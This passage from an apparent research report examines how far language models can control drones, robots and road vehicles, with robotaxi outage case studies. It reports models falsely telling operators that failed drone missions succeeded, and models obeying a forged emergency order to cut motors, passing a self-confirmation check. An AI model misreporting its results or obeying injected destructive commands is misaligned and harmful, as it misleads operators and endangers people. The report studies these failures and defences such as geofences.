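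The paper contrasts this with a survey flight in which the autopilot held the plan and the server recorded progress. The drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 items, even though the program in charge was disconnected for four minutes. The paper concludes that whichever part of a system holds the state should also report on it.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison does not prove the diagnosis. A script, not a language model, controlled the successful flight, so two things changed at once. Each of the nine models also had only one scored attempt. Where Ramos Silva and Burke corrected the server's false reports and flew again, some failures disappeared and others did not, so part of the problem lies with the models. Earlier versions of the test also cut some flights off after 90 exchanges between the model and the server, and raising that limit to 150 accounts for one of the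 three successes.

The false reports may matter more than the failures. In total, 123 of the scored trials failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator. In 30 of the 62, the model was repeating a false message from the server, and in the other 32 the error was its own. In one trial, the drone should have been at its launch point, but the model declared the mission complete and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 metres away.

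If a model falsely reports that a drone has succeeded, the operator doesn't know to send it again and sends the next machine out on false information. An orchestrator with several machines could repeat that mistake many times before anyone checked. Models rarely made false claims when there were visible signs that something was wrong. They made none in 18 trials of failures with a plainly visible error message.

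### On real aircraft

Ramos Silva and Burke then used the same server to fly three real quadcopters. One ran ArduPilot and flew indoors without GPS, using a laser rangefinder and a camera that tracks the ground to find its position. The other two, running ArduPilot and PX4, flew with GPS in an outdoor net cage about six metres across. A human safety pilot could take over by radio at any time.

The most demanding task was one the models had not seen before. Each had to roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move one metre that way, land and switch off the motors. Models from five companies all completed it on both GPS aircraft, giving the headline result of ten out of ten.

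That figure counts pairings of a model with an aircraft. The ten pairings took twenty attempts in total, between one and four each, and the operator adjusted the instructions during the day to suit conditions. So the result shows that every pairing can work, but it is not a success rate. A slower model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed the task on its fifth attempt. Three of its earlier attempts ended because the ArduPilot drone could fly only briefly before overheating, and the model had not finished processing in that time.

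During the flights, heat from nearby electronics also distorted one drone's pressure sensor, a problem no language model could have avoided. When the propellers cooled the sensor, the autopilot registered the change as a climb and lowered the drone to compensate, while every display showed a steady height. A model that repeated the displayed height would have reported the wrong altitude.

Access to the models cost 22 cents for a whole day of flights with two aircraft. Batteries, the safety pilot's time and the risk of breaking a drone were far more expensive, so only 27 real flights were scored. Of those, 25 succeeded.

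### What the server's checks stop

DroneServer checks who sent each command, what the drone is doing, and whether the command breaks a limit on height, speed or position. These checks add about 0.12 milliseconds to a command that typically takes more than 200 milliseconds, so omitting them would save almost no time.

To test the geofence, Ramos Silva and Burke told the models to fly 50 kilometres north. The models refused in 48 of the 110 trials and tried in the other 62, but the server blocked the flight every time. With a real drone in mid-air, the server also rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the drone held its position and landed normally.

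A fence like this works whether the bad command comes from a misreading, a hostile message or a strange plan. But whoever runs the server sets the fence's limits, so it restrains a careful operator's model when the model goes wrong but does not restrain a hostile operator.

The confirmation step was weaker than the altitude limit. In one test, the models received a forged emergency order to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight records. The altitude limit stopped the climb every time. But for the most dangerous commands, the server asks the same model that gave the command to confirm it. Models that persisted completed this step and cut the simulated drone's motors. Ramos Silva and Burke propose, but have not built, a second confirmation through a channel that the model cannot use.

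In the main experiment, only Grok 4.20 carried out a destructive command. It cut the motors in all ten of its trials with reasoning switched off and in none with it on.

Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 attacks of their own, and the server handled each as they intended. They concede that this is limited evidence, since they both designed the defences and chose the attacks, and no outside team has tried to break the defences. They had missed weaknesses before, such as a PX4 simulator that accepted commands from anyone on the internet until they closed off their network.

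### Four ways to control a machine

Drones are easier for a language model than many other robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models on legged robots, a robot arm and simple control problems, though not on aircraft. The study comes from Anthropic, which also makes half of the models in it. It compares four ways for a model to control a machine:

- *Direct control.* The model chooses each movement, such as the force on every joint.
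- *Programmatic control.* The model writes a program, and the program runs the machine.
- *Policy control.* A separate, already trained network moves the machine, and the language model gives it higher-level instructions.
- *Reinforcement learning supervision.* The model designs the training of a new network, which then runs the machine.

| Method | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a four-legged robot balanced; Claude Mythos Preview completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with a robot arm | Many models completed no kitchen task |
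| Programmatic control | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, with similar results for Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 | No model got a humanoid robot to stand up |
| Policy control | Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks | No model could take a real robot once round an office corridor |
| Reinforcement learning supervision | GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best networks for legged robots | No trained network got the humanoid to stand up |

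In tests of direct and programmatic control of legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model prepared its answer. Direct control requires about 83 corrections a second, but a language model without extended reasoning replies only 0.2 to 0.4 times a second, which is between 200 and 400 times too slow. Without the pause, every robot would have fallen over, and the test would have measured only speed. The scores therefore show what a much faster model might be able to do, but overstate what the same models could do with a real robot today.

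The simulator was not paused for the robot arm, since an arm bolted to a table can wait for its next instruction. A drone can also wait, as long as its autopilot keeps it hovering.

A language model supervising a machine's own control software is most useful on tasks the software can't do, and can worsen performance on tasks it already does well. Berman and colleagues had the models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that can already move the arm. On 40 familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models kept overriding sound movements. Mythos Preview did so more often than some of its predecessors. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, however, the best supervisors sometimes succeeded.

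Many failures came from models misjudging where the robot was or which way it faced. On a real four-legged robot, Opus 4.6 misjudged the position of a rubbish bin as safely to one side and walked into it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast charged at its target's reflection in a glass door. Simple aids worked better than more elaborate pictures. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration, and a pointer that identified objects and measured their distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten tasks.

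Outdoors, GPS and the autopilot supply a drone's position and heading as numbers, which language models handle far better than they judge space from images. This advantage disappears indoors, or wherever GPS fails and the model has to navigate by camera.

### When the model writes the software

Two other lines of research test how well models can connect to a machine and write the programs that run it. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split randomly into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. In a test before the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone got stuck on how to connect to the robot.

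Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the experiment for the second phase of *Project Fetch*, with Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model completed four tasks in an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. The same tasks had taken the human team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without Claude 361 minutes.

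The model still could not make the robot dog bring back the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball but could not adjust each push based on the result of the last one. The human teams had also failed to automate this step, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Each human group had only one team, so the exact ratios mean little. But connecting to an unfamiliar robot, which had delayed both the human teams and the older model, now takes minutes.

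Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* applied the same idea to a drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, divided the job into five parts, and the models had to write software for each: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying it between rooms, recognising the person and following them. The baseline was software that Andon Labs' staff had written with the help of coding models.

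Of the 15 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten simulations, it matched the standard at least once on four of the five parts, but on average it did so on three. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models' consistent performance lags about six months behind their best performance.

On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the standard did, but it could not get the drone from one room to another. Its poor map of the office led to poor estimates of the drone's position, which led it to fly the drone at a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

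Anthropic and Andon Labs expect models to be able to do the whole task once they can build a good map. They would probably succeed occasionally, but a dependable system would need more than a better map, because even the best model fell short on average in two of the five parts. The drone also flew slowly, in a single office with few people, so the result may not apply to a street or a crowd.

### Which tasks are reliable

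The leading models can reliably fly one drone through a short task outdoors if each step is a command the autopilot already understands. The best models can also start a prepared mission and leave the autopilot to fly it, though less dependably on PX4. Models are still unreliable at supervising a mission for many minutes, meeting tight deadlines and navigating by camera alone. They do well when other software tracks time, position and progress but badly when they must do so themselves, and flying skill explains little of this difference.

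Language models can sometimes recover from a failed command. In Ramos Silva and Burke's experiment, when the server rejected a command or a command failed during an ordinary task, the models still completed the task in 69% of trials on ArduPilot and 53% on PX4. Four models recovered every time on ArduPilot, and neither version of Grok 4.20 ever did.

A language model can already be connected to a single drone, but there is much less evidence for connecting one to several at once. Ramos Silva and Burke had each model fly one aircraft, and they leave coordinating swarms to future work. A model that loses track of one survey would presumably do worse with five, though it might not have to keep track of them. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, the model only had to recognise that the pilot had five drones, and an ordinary optimisation program divided the forest among them.

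## Whether a language model can command a road vehicle

A drone with an open autopilot accepts orders to fly to a given point from any program connected to it, but few cars accept similar commands. Language models have three roles in driving. They can be part of the driving software, an assistant in the cabin, or a dispatcher that decides where the vehicle goes. What a model can command depends heavily on its role.

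### Inside the driving stack

Some developers now build a car's driving software around a vision-language model. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such model. It takes images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, and can also take text such as navigation instructions. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds.

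NVIDIA's engineers put the usual limit for real-time driving at about 100 milliseconds. The model Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, including 70 to write a 40-token explanation. A separate part of the network then produces the path in under nine milliseconds. Writing out the path token by token instead would raise the total to 312 milliseconds.

The engineers tested the model in 75 simulated 20-second scenarios chosen for their difficulty. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version that gave no explanations. It came too close to other traffic in 3%, compared with 4% for the version without explanations, a difference well within the margin of error. The other road users in the simulator replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. NVIDIA also reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human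 intervention, but it does not give the distance, so the road test is weak evidence of reliability.

A good explanation does not guarantee that the car will do what it describes. When the engineers rewarded the model only for better explanations, its explanation grades rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but a score for how well its driving matched the explanations fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, separates language that developers use in training, language that shapes the plan on the road, and language that explains a decision afterwards. Only language that shapes the plan could let an outside program direct the car.

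### Whether the car follows the instruction

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions change what driving models do. Each model faced the same scene twice with conflicting instructions, such as to turn left and to go straight on, when both were safe and possible. A car that always turned left would obey half of these instructions, but never both in a pair.

In a driving simulator, each system received 64 pairs in three different wordings, which made 384 runs. LMDrive, the best of the six main systems at single instructions, completed 12% of them and no pairs at all. The two rates are related by

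success on single instructions − success on pairs = ½ × share of pairs with exactly one success.

LMDrive obeyed one instruction but not its opposite in about 24% of pairs, and obeyed neither in the rest. Across the six systems, 93% of successful runs were paired with a run in which the system failed to follow the opposite instruction.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, drove well but did not reliably follow instructions. In 60 runs through scenes reconstructed from real roads, it never crashed or left the road, and it scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route. However, when given a pair of different instructions for the same scene, it never completed both. In one scene, it got a perfect driving score both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, but it did not complete the lane change.

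You et al. also compared the paths that models planned on recorded drives. The reference paths for two opposite instructions lay about four metres apart on average. When the instruction changed, the paths of four models moved by only 18 to 36 centimetres.

These results suggest that an orchestrator could not direct a car through a journey with verbal instructions alone. But they come from research models, some of which had to drive in simulated places unlike their training data, so part of the failure may come from poor driving rather than from not following instructions. The test also deliberately left out the navigation system, which an orchestrator could use to set a destination without giving turn-by-turn instructions.

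No system succeeded in any of the 504 runs with complicated orders, which involved visiting places in order, switching to a fallback when a condition applied, or returning to a place mentioned earlier. An orchestrator could avoid some of these failures by sending each leg as a separate trip, but it would then have to keep track of the mission, which models did badly with drones.

### In the cabin

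Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have built language models into their voice assistants. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) lists windows, climate, lighting, navigation, charging and communication among the things such assistants can control. A change to the navigation would alter where a self-driving car goes, whereas in a car with a human at the wheel it only alters the directions on the screen.

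In the paper's system, AgentGuardUtil, a language model proposes an action and ordinary code makes the decisive checks against the manufacturer's rules. Its developers entered it in a competition based on CAR-bench, a test that *TRACE* (2026) describes. In CAR-bench, a simulated driver sends requests to an assistant that has 58 tools and must obey 19 rules. In some tasks a tool is missing, and the assistant has to admit it can't do the job.

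Assistants like these still make mistakes. *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated BMW's CarExpert, which answers questions about the car. When asked about the light that warns of a vehicle in the next lane, CarExpert recommended braking immediately, which could cause a crash. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tested an industrial assistant with six language models. A simulated user with deliberate strategies exposed almost three times as many kinds of failure per conversation as one without them.

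*From Intent to Action* (2026) tests how models authorise voice commands in 202 scenarios and recommends independent permission checks between the model and anything it can operate. Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server has much the same arrangement.

In Talk2Drive, a public research program, a spoken request can change how the car drives. Speech recognition turns the request into text, a language model chooses a script, and the script operates the vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested four language models in a sandbox with 30 spoken commands each.

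For three of the models, the average delay between speech and action was 1.8 to 3.7 seconds. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 43 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that the program uses by default, refused the request "Stop here please". In another case, the speech recognition produced no text from an order to slow down and move right, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a lane change to the left.

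Feakins and colleagues present these as failures that can happen, and 30 commands are too few to show how often they do. They compared the models with Talk2Drive's simple keyword rule, which is a rough standard because it responds to "Please speed up" by changing lanes. The models agreed with the rule 57% to 70% of the time, and some of the disagreements may have been improvements.

Alpamayo-R1 is much faster than Talk2Drive partly because it is a small model built for driving and writes only a few words before each path. Talk2Drive has to wait for speech recognition and then for a large general-purpose model. Such a model can choose a destination or suggest a manoeuvre, but it is far too slow to steer.

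### Above the vehicle

Dispatching suits a language model better, for the same reasons that planning a drone's mission does. The dispatcher chooses a car, gives it a pick-up point and a destination, and waits. The task resembles the flight to the nearest hospital in Ramos Silva and Burke's experiment.

The evidence for cars is only indirect, because You et al. and Feakins et al. tested models with one vehicle at a time rather than a fleet. A language model with a tool for booking rides could still do the core of the job as an ordinary customer, though it could only order, change and cancel trips.

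Robotaxi companies give more influence to their own remote assistants. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports what seven American companies said about these workers in 2026. When a car cannot proceed, or its software is uncertain how to, an assistant gives it guidance or approval. The software generally keeps control of the steering, brakes and acceleration. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

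Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also distinguishes advice from control. Only its American team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio suggests most cars need no help most of the time, but none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars need it.

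Delay is one reason to advise a car instead of steering it. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo reported a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those overseas, while May Mobility's worst case was 500. A language model that took three seconds to answer would be too slow to drive a car remotely, but it could advise one that had already stopped.

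### Why a robotaxi is harder to redirect than a drone

MAVLink is a public standard, so anyone can learn which commands a drone accepts. Robotaxi companies keep the connection between their servers and their cars private and offer customers an app for booking trips. Someone who wanted more control would have to work for the company or break into its systems.

The company also limits its cars to an area it has prepared in advance, and the app does not accept trips outside that area. A robotaxi customer cannot enlarge the service area, whereas a drone's operator can usually change the drone's geofence.

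Within that area, a destination specifies only where the car's trip ends. If the route leads to a closed street or a crowd, the driving software is supposed to stop or find another way, whatever the dispatcher wants. A drone's autopilot often can't assess what is ahead in a comparable way. Several companies have designed their robotaxis to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff when they need help.

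All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

This case suggests that a car is least able to reject wrong advice when it requests help, because it does so when it has trouble interpreting a scene. One case cannot show how often advice overrides the car's own decision. A language model doing the assistant's job could make the same kind of mistake without controlling the steering.

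### Robotaxi services in late 2026

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Stumpf also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The plan comes from unnamed sources, so the figure for the existing fleet is more reliable.

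*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city count of Waymo's commercial driverless services, which operated in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area but only dozens in Denver. Its service areas ranged from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas and Houston to more than 900 in Phoenix.

These boundaries are expanding quickly. In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A safeguard that depends on service areas being small will therefore protect fewer places each year.

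California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also reports that the cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. An empty car driving across a city is therefore ordinary and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. The total number of robotaxi rides is higher than Waymo's figures, because Tesla and Zoox in the United States and Baidu in China also run robotaxis.

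### Vehicles with more open controls

Other ground vehicles accept outside commands more readily. Openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, steers and controls the speed of many ordinary cars but needs an attentive driver. Research cars may accept manoeuvres from a script, as in Talk2Drive. ArduPilot also runs on small wheeled rovers, which accept much the same MAVLink messages as drones.

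| Vehicle | What an outside program can command | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | A trip, with a customer's powers | Private interface, service area and the car's own driving software |
| Car with openpilot | Steering and speed, through software that anyone can read and change | It needs a driver who watches the road |
| Research car | Single manoeuvres, such as a lane change | Such cars are few, and engineers normally supervise them |
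| Small off-road rover | Points to drive to | It does not understand traffic |

The connection premise probably holds almost as well for a rover on open ground as it does for a drone. A rover can also stop and wait for its next order without having to stay airborne. Anthropic's experiment with robot dogs also suggests that the premise holds for ground robots.

The vehicles that are easiest to command are also the worst at driving in traffic. A robotaxi can drive across a city but accepts only trip requests, while a rover will drive to any point it is given but does not stop for red lights. Military vehicles such as Scout AI's differ because their owners want them to accept orders from an orchestrator.

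Published driving models could narrow this gap. Developers have released the weights of the systems that You and colleagues tested, including Alpamayo 1.5. Using one on a road would still require extensive testing and a car with suitable cameras, computers and electronic controls. The results on obedience also suggest that such a car would not reliably follow instructions.

### Whether self-driving cars would make attacks easier

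Anyone who can drive can already use a car as a weapon. The R Street Institute's *Autonomous cars could stop vehicle-ramming terrorism* quotes an FBI warning that ramming needs "minimal prior training or experience" and suits attackers with little access to explosives. RAND's *Vehicular Terrorism* (2017) counted about 40 deliberate vehicle attacks worldwide since 2000. A human attacker can also pick a target on the spot and steer around obstacles.

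Autonomy would remove the need for a driver who is willing to die or go to prison. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports the security firm F-Secure's claim of "concrete evidence" that ISIS was considering self-driving cars for ramming or in place of suicide bombers. One person might also send several vehicles at once, a worry Brundage and colleagues raised about drones. A 2014 FBI report, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, warned that autonomy could make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon than it is today".

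Caleb Watney, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, took the opposite view. He argued that self-driving cars would make ramming much harder, though not impossible. RAND's 2017 commentary likewise suggested that manufacturers could program cars to rule out such attacks, but warned that hackers might get around this.

Watney has the better argument about ramming. The attacker would need the car to do what its software is designed above all to avoid, and choosing a destination cannot make it do that. They would have to alter the car or its software, which takes far more skill than driving. But this protection may save few people for now, because an attacker can use an ordinary car instead.

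A language model would contribute little to such an attack. If someone had already altered the car's software, removing the model would leave the car just as dangerous, so the model fails the removal test for composition. It could help direct several vehicles, but an ordinary program could too, and language models are poor at the timing this requires.

Collision avoidance does not prevent an attack in which the vehicle only has to deliver a bomb, one of the uses F-Secure had in mind. In such an attack, autonomy could replace a human driver. As with drones, though, the attacker still has to obtain the explosive, and a robotaxi company has the customer's account, a record of the trip and the ability to stop the car.

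All these assessments date from before robotaxi services reached their present size, so they are forecasts rather than findings. They barely cover watching or following people.

### Mistakes in ordinary driving

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became senior safety adviser to the American road safety agency in 2021, worries less about attackers than about whether the technology works. She set out five criticisms in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023).

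Human error remains after the driver is removed, because programmers also make mistakes, and theirs can stay hidden until a crash. The failures are also hard to predict. By May 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking hard for no obvious reason.

Her third criticism is that statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The car hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both vehicles.

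The fourth concerns maintenance, since a model goes out of date as the world changes. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct laser readings.

Finally, self-driving cars stop when their software cannot resolve an uncertainty. This keeps the car safe but can cause trouble for the city, for example when a stopped car blocks a fire engine.

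Cummings's examples are now at least three years old. Many involve Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, or driver-assistance systems that need human supervision. They show ways these systems can fail, but not how often the cars of 2026 do. But her claim that driving software and language models rest on the same principles is more literally true now than when she made it, because driving models such as Alpamayo-R1 are built around a language model.

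In the bus crash, the car's software relied on a confident but wrong guess from one of its parts instead of a correct sensor reading. A language model that advised or dispatched the car would add another source of such guesses, from outside the vehicle. The school bus case suggests that a car may sometimes act on them.

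## What cloud access adds to the combination

A robotaxi receives its trips over a data link, and sometimes its advice too. The premise of reach is that such links make a composite system more dangerous. But "cloud access" can mean four things, and they have different effects:

- *Computing power.* A machine can use models that are too large for it to carry.
- *Central command.* One program can direct machines in many places.
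- *Other services.* The orchestrator can use maps, payments, messages and records.
- *Exposure.* Intruders can try to reach the system over the same network.

A system can have some of these without the others. For example, a laptop that directs five drones by radio has central command but does not use the cloud.

### Computing power and delay

Small aircraft can spare little weight or energy for computers, and Ramos Silva and Burke present the cloud as a way round this limit. A single data-centre graphics processor can draw 700 watts, several times what a small camera drone uses to hover.

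The price is delay. While a vehicle waits for an answer, it covers

distance = speed × delay.

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so a two-second reply costs it about 28 metres.

| Delay | Where it arises | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The usual limit for real-time driving software | 1.4 metres |
| 0.3 seconds | A lag that can make remote driving dangerous | 4.2 metres |
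| 2 seconds | A fairly quick reply from a large remote model | 28 metres |
| 3.1 seconds | GPT-5.2's average delay in the Talk2Drive tests | 43 metres |

The car also needs distance to brake. Hard braking on a dry road cuts a car's speed by seven metres a second every second, so stopping from 50 kilometres an hour takes about 14 metres. Waiting two seconds for a remote model before braking would raise the total to 42 metres, compared with 15 for a car whose own software reacted in a tenth of a second.

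The network also adds delay, so a faster model would not solve the problem. Waymo reported a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American remote assistants. At that delay each way, sending a camera image to a server and getting a command back would take 300 milliseconds even if the model answered instantly, which is three times the limit for real-time driving. Closer servers and better networks could reduce the delay, but steering software has to meet its deadline every time, and a mobile connection may slow down in a crowd or drop in a tunnel.

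A pedestrian can walk almost three metres in two seconds, most of the width of a traffic lane, so a steering command based on an image that old could be badly wrong. A remote model can therefore plan a journey, which tolerates such delays, but can't steer the vehicle.

The extra computing power still matters because the small models are weak at planning. The small models that Ramos Silva and Burke ran on a laptop failed six of eight tasks, while most of the large models that companies host on servers did well on the ordinary tasks.

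### One command for many machines

Only the owner of a large fleet of autonomous cars can command all of it centrally. Waymo can send an instruction to all its cars, but a customer's program can only book trips one at a time. Drone operators have more freedom, because one server could direct drones in several cities if each had a mobile data connection. Even a good hand-held controller reaches only about 20 kilometres in the open and far less among buildings. A language model may not be able to keep track of all the drones, since models often lost track of a single one.

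The best evidence about central command comes from accidents in which many robotaxis stopped at about the same time.

#### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. At a dark signal, Waymo's cars are designed to stop and take turns with other drivers, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

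Waymo wrote that the backlog caused delays "in some cases", which seems to understate the problem, given the city's figures. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, though some stoppages may have happened away from signals. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 times that somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

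SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. This is probably the number of stoppages rather than cars, because Bloomberg counted just over 1,200 cars in Waymo's San Francisco area fleet in September 2026, after nine more months of growth.

Waymo blames the number of requests, but the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach an assistant at all, but no published figures separate them from the cars that waited in the queue.

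In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute, which is plenty while the requests are largely independent. But a power cut makes requests arrive together. If 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last one in the queue waits about seven minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

The stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that freeing one robotaxi may require moving another first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Missy Cummings, the former road safety adviser, told Reuters that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The engineer Philip Koopman argued in the same report, published by Cyprus Mail as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts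 over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. In effect, this moved part of the decision from remote staff back to the car.

#### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. It is unclear whether this failure was larger than San Francisco's, because the Wuhan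 figure counts cars and the San Francisco figure counts stoppages.

The most likely cause is a lost connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and a safety rule then made them stop where they were. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) also suspected the communication link. But Baidu had still not commented on the cause later in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and nobody has published a technical investigation that would establish the cause.

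Stopping is usually sensible for a single car that can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street. On Wuhan's ring roads, it led to several rear-end collisions and left one passenger on an elevated road for almost two hours. The car's emergency button did not bring help. Passengers said the app still showed their trips as running normally. Similarly, language models reported failed drone missions as successes to Ramos Silva and Burke's operators.

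Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that China had suspended new licences for driverless vehicles after the cars stopped. Baidu's service took about four months to return to parts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A mandatory national standard, in draft since June, would require a self-driving car to choose a reasonable course by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

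These cases support the reach premise for accidents. A power cut or a fault in one company's systems affected vehicles across a city, with no attacker and no payload. If a language model dispatched the vehicles, they would all depend on it too. The parts of a combined system would also have different fallbacks. If the connection failed, a drone might fly home while the van that carried it stopped in traffic.

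#### Faults and remedies in every car

Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake while their connection is working. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. After another incident the next day, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then withdrew freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

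Central command was part of the problem here, but it also provided the remedy. No owner of ordinary cars could have taken a whole fleet off the freeways in five metropolitan areas at once. But a remedy applied to every car may also fail in every car. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It later had to pause service in Atlanta after another car did the same. On 18 November, it paused service in San Francisco when cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

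### Maps, payments, messages and records

Online services let an orchestrator do more without any change to the machines. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes an assistant that books meetings with only two tools, one that checks when people are free and another that sends invitations. He considers such systems arbitrarily powerful in principle, limited only by the model and its tools. It can be very hard to judge whether a given tool is safe, because some tools can run any command on the user's computer.

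The courier firm's dispatcher can use a map service to turn an address into a destination, as models did when they sent a drone to the nearest hospital. If the same system were following a person, it could use records to narrow the search from a city to a few streets, and it could pay someone to do a task its machines can't do, such as knocking on a door.

This complicates the argument about new harm, because if records alone reveal where someone lives and works, the drones add little and, by the removal test, may not belong to the dangerous combination at all. The services also have safeguards that an open-source drone lacks. A payment is normally tied to an account holder, and a company that sells records can refuse a customer or log their searches.

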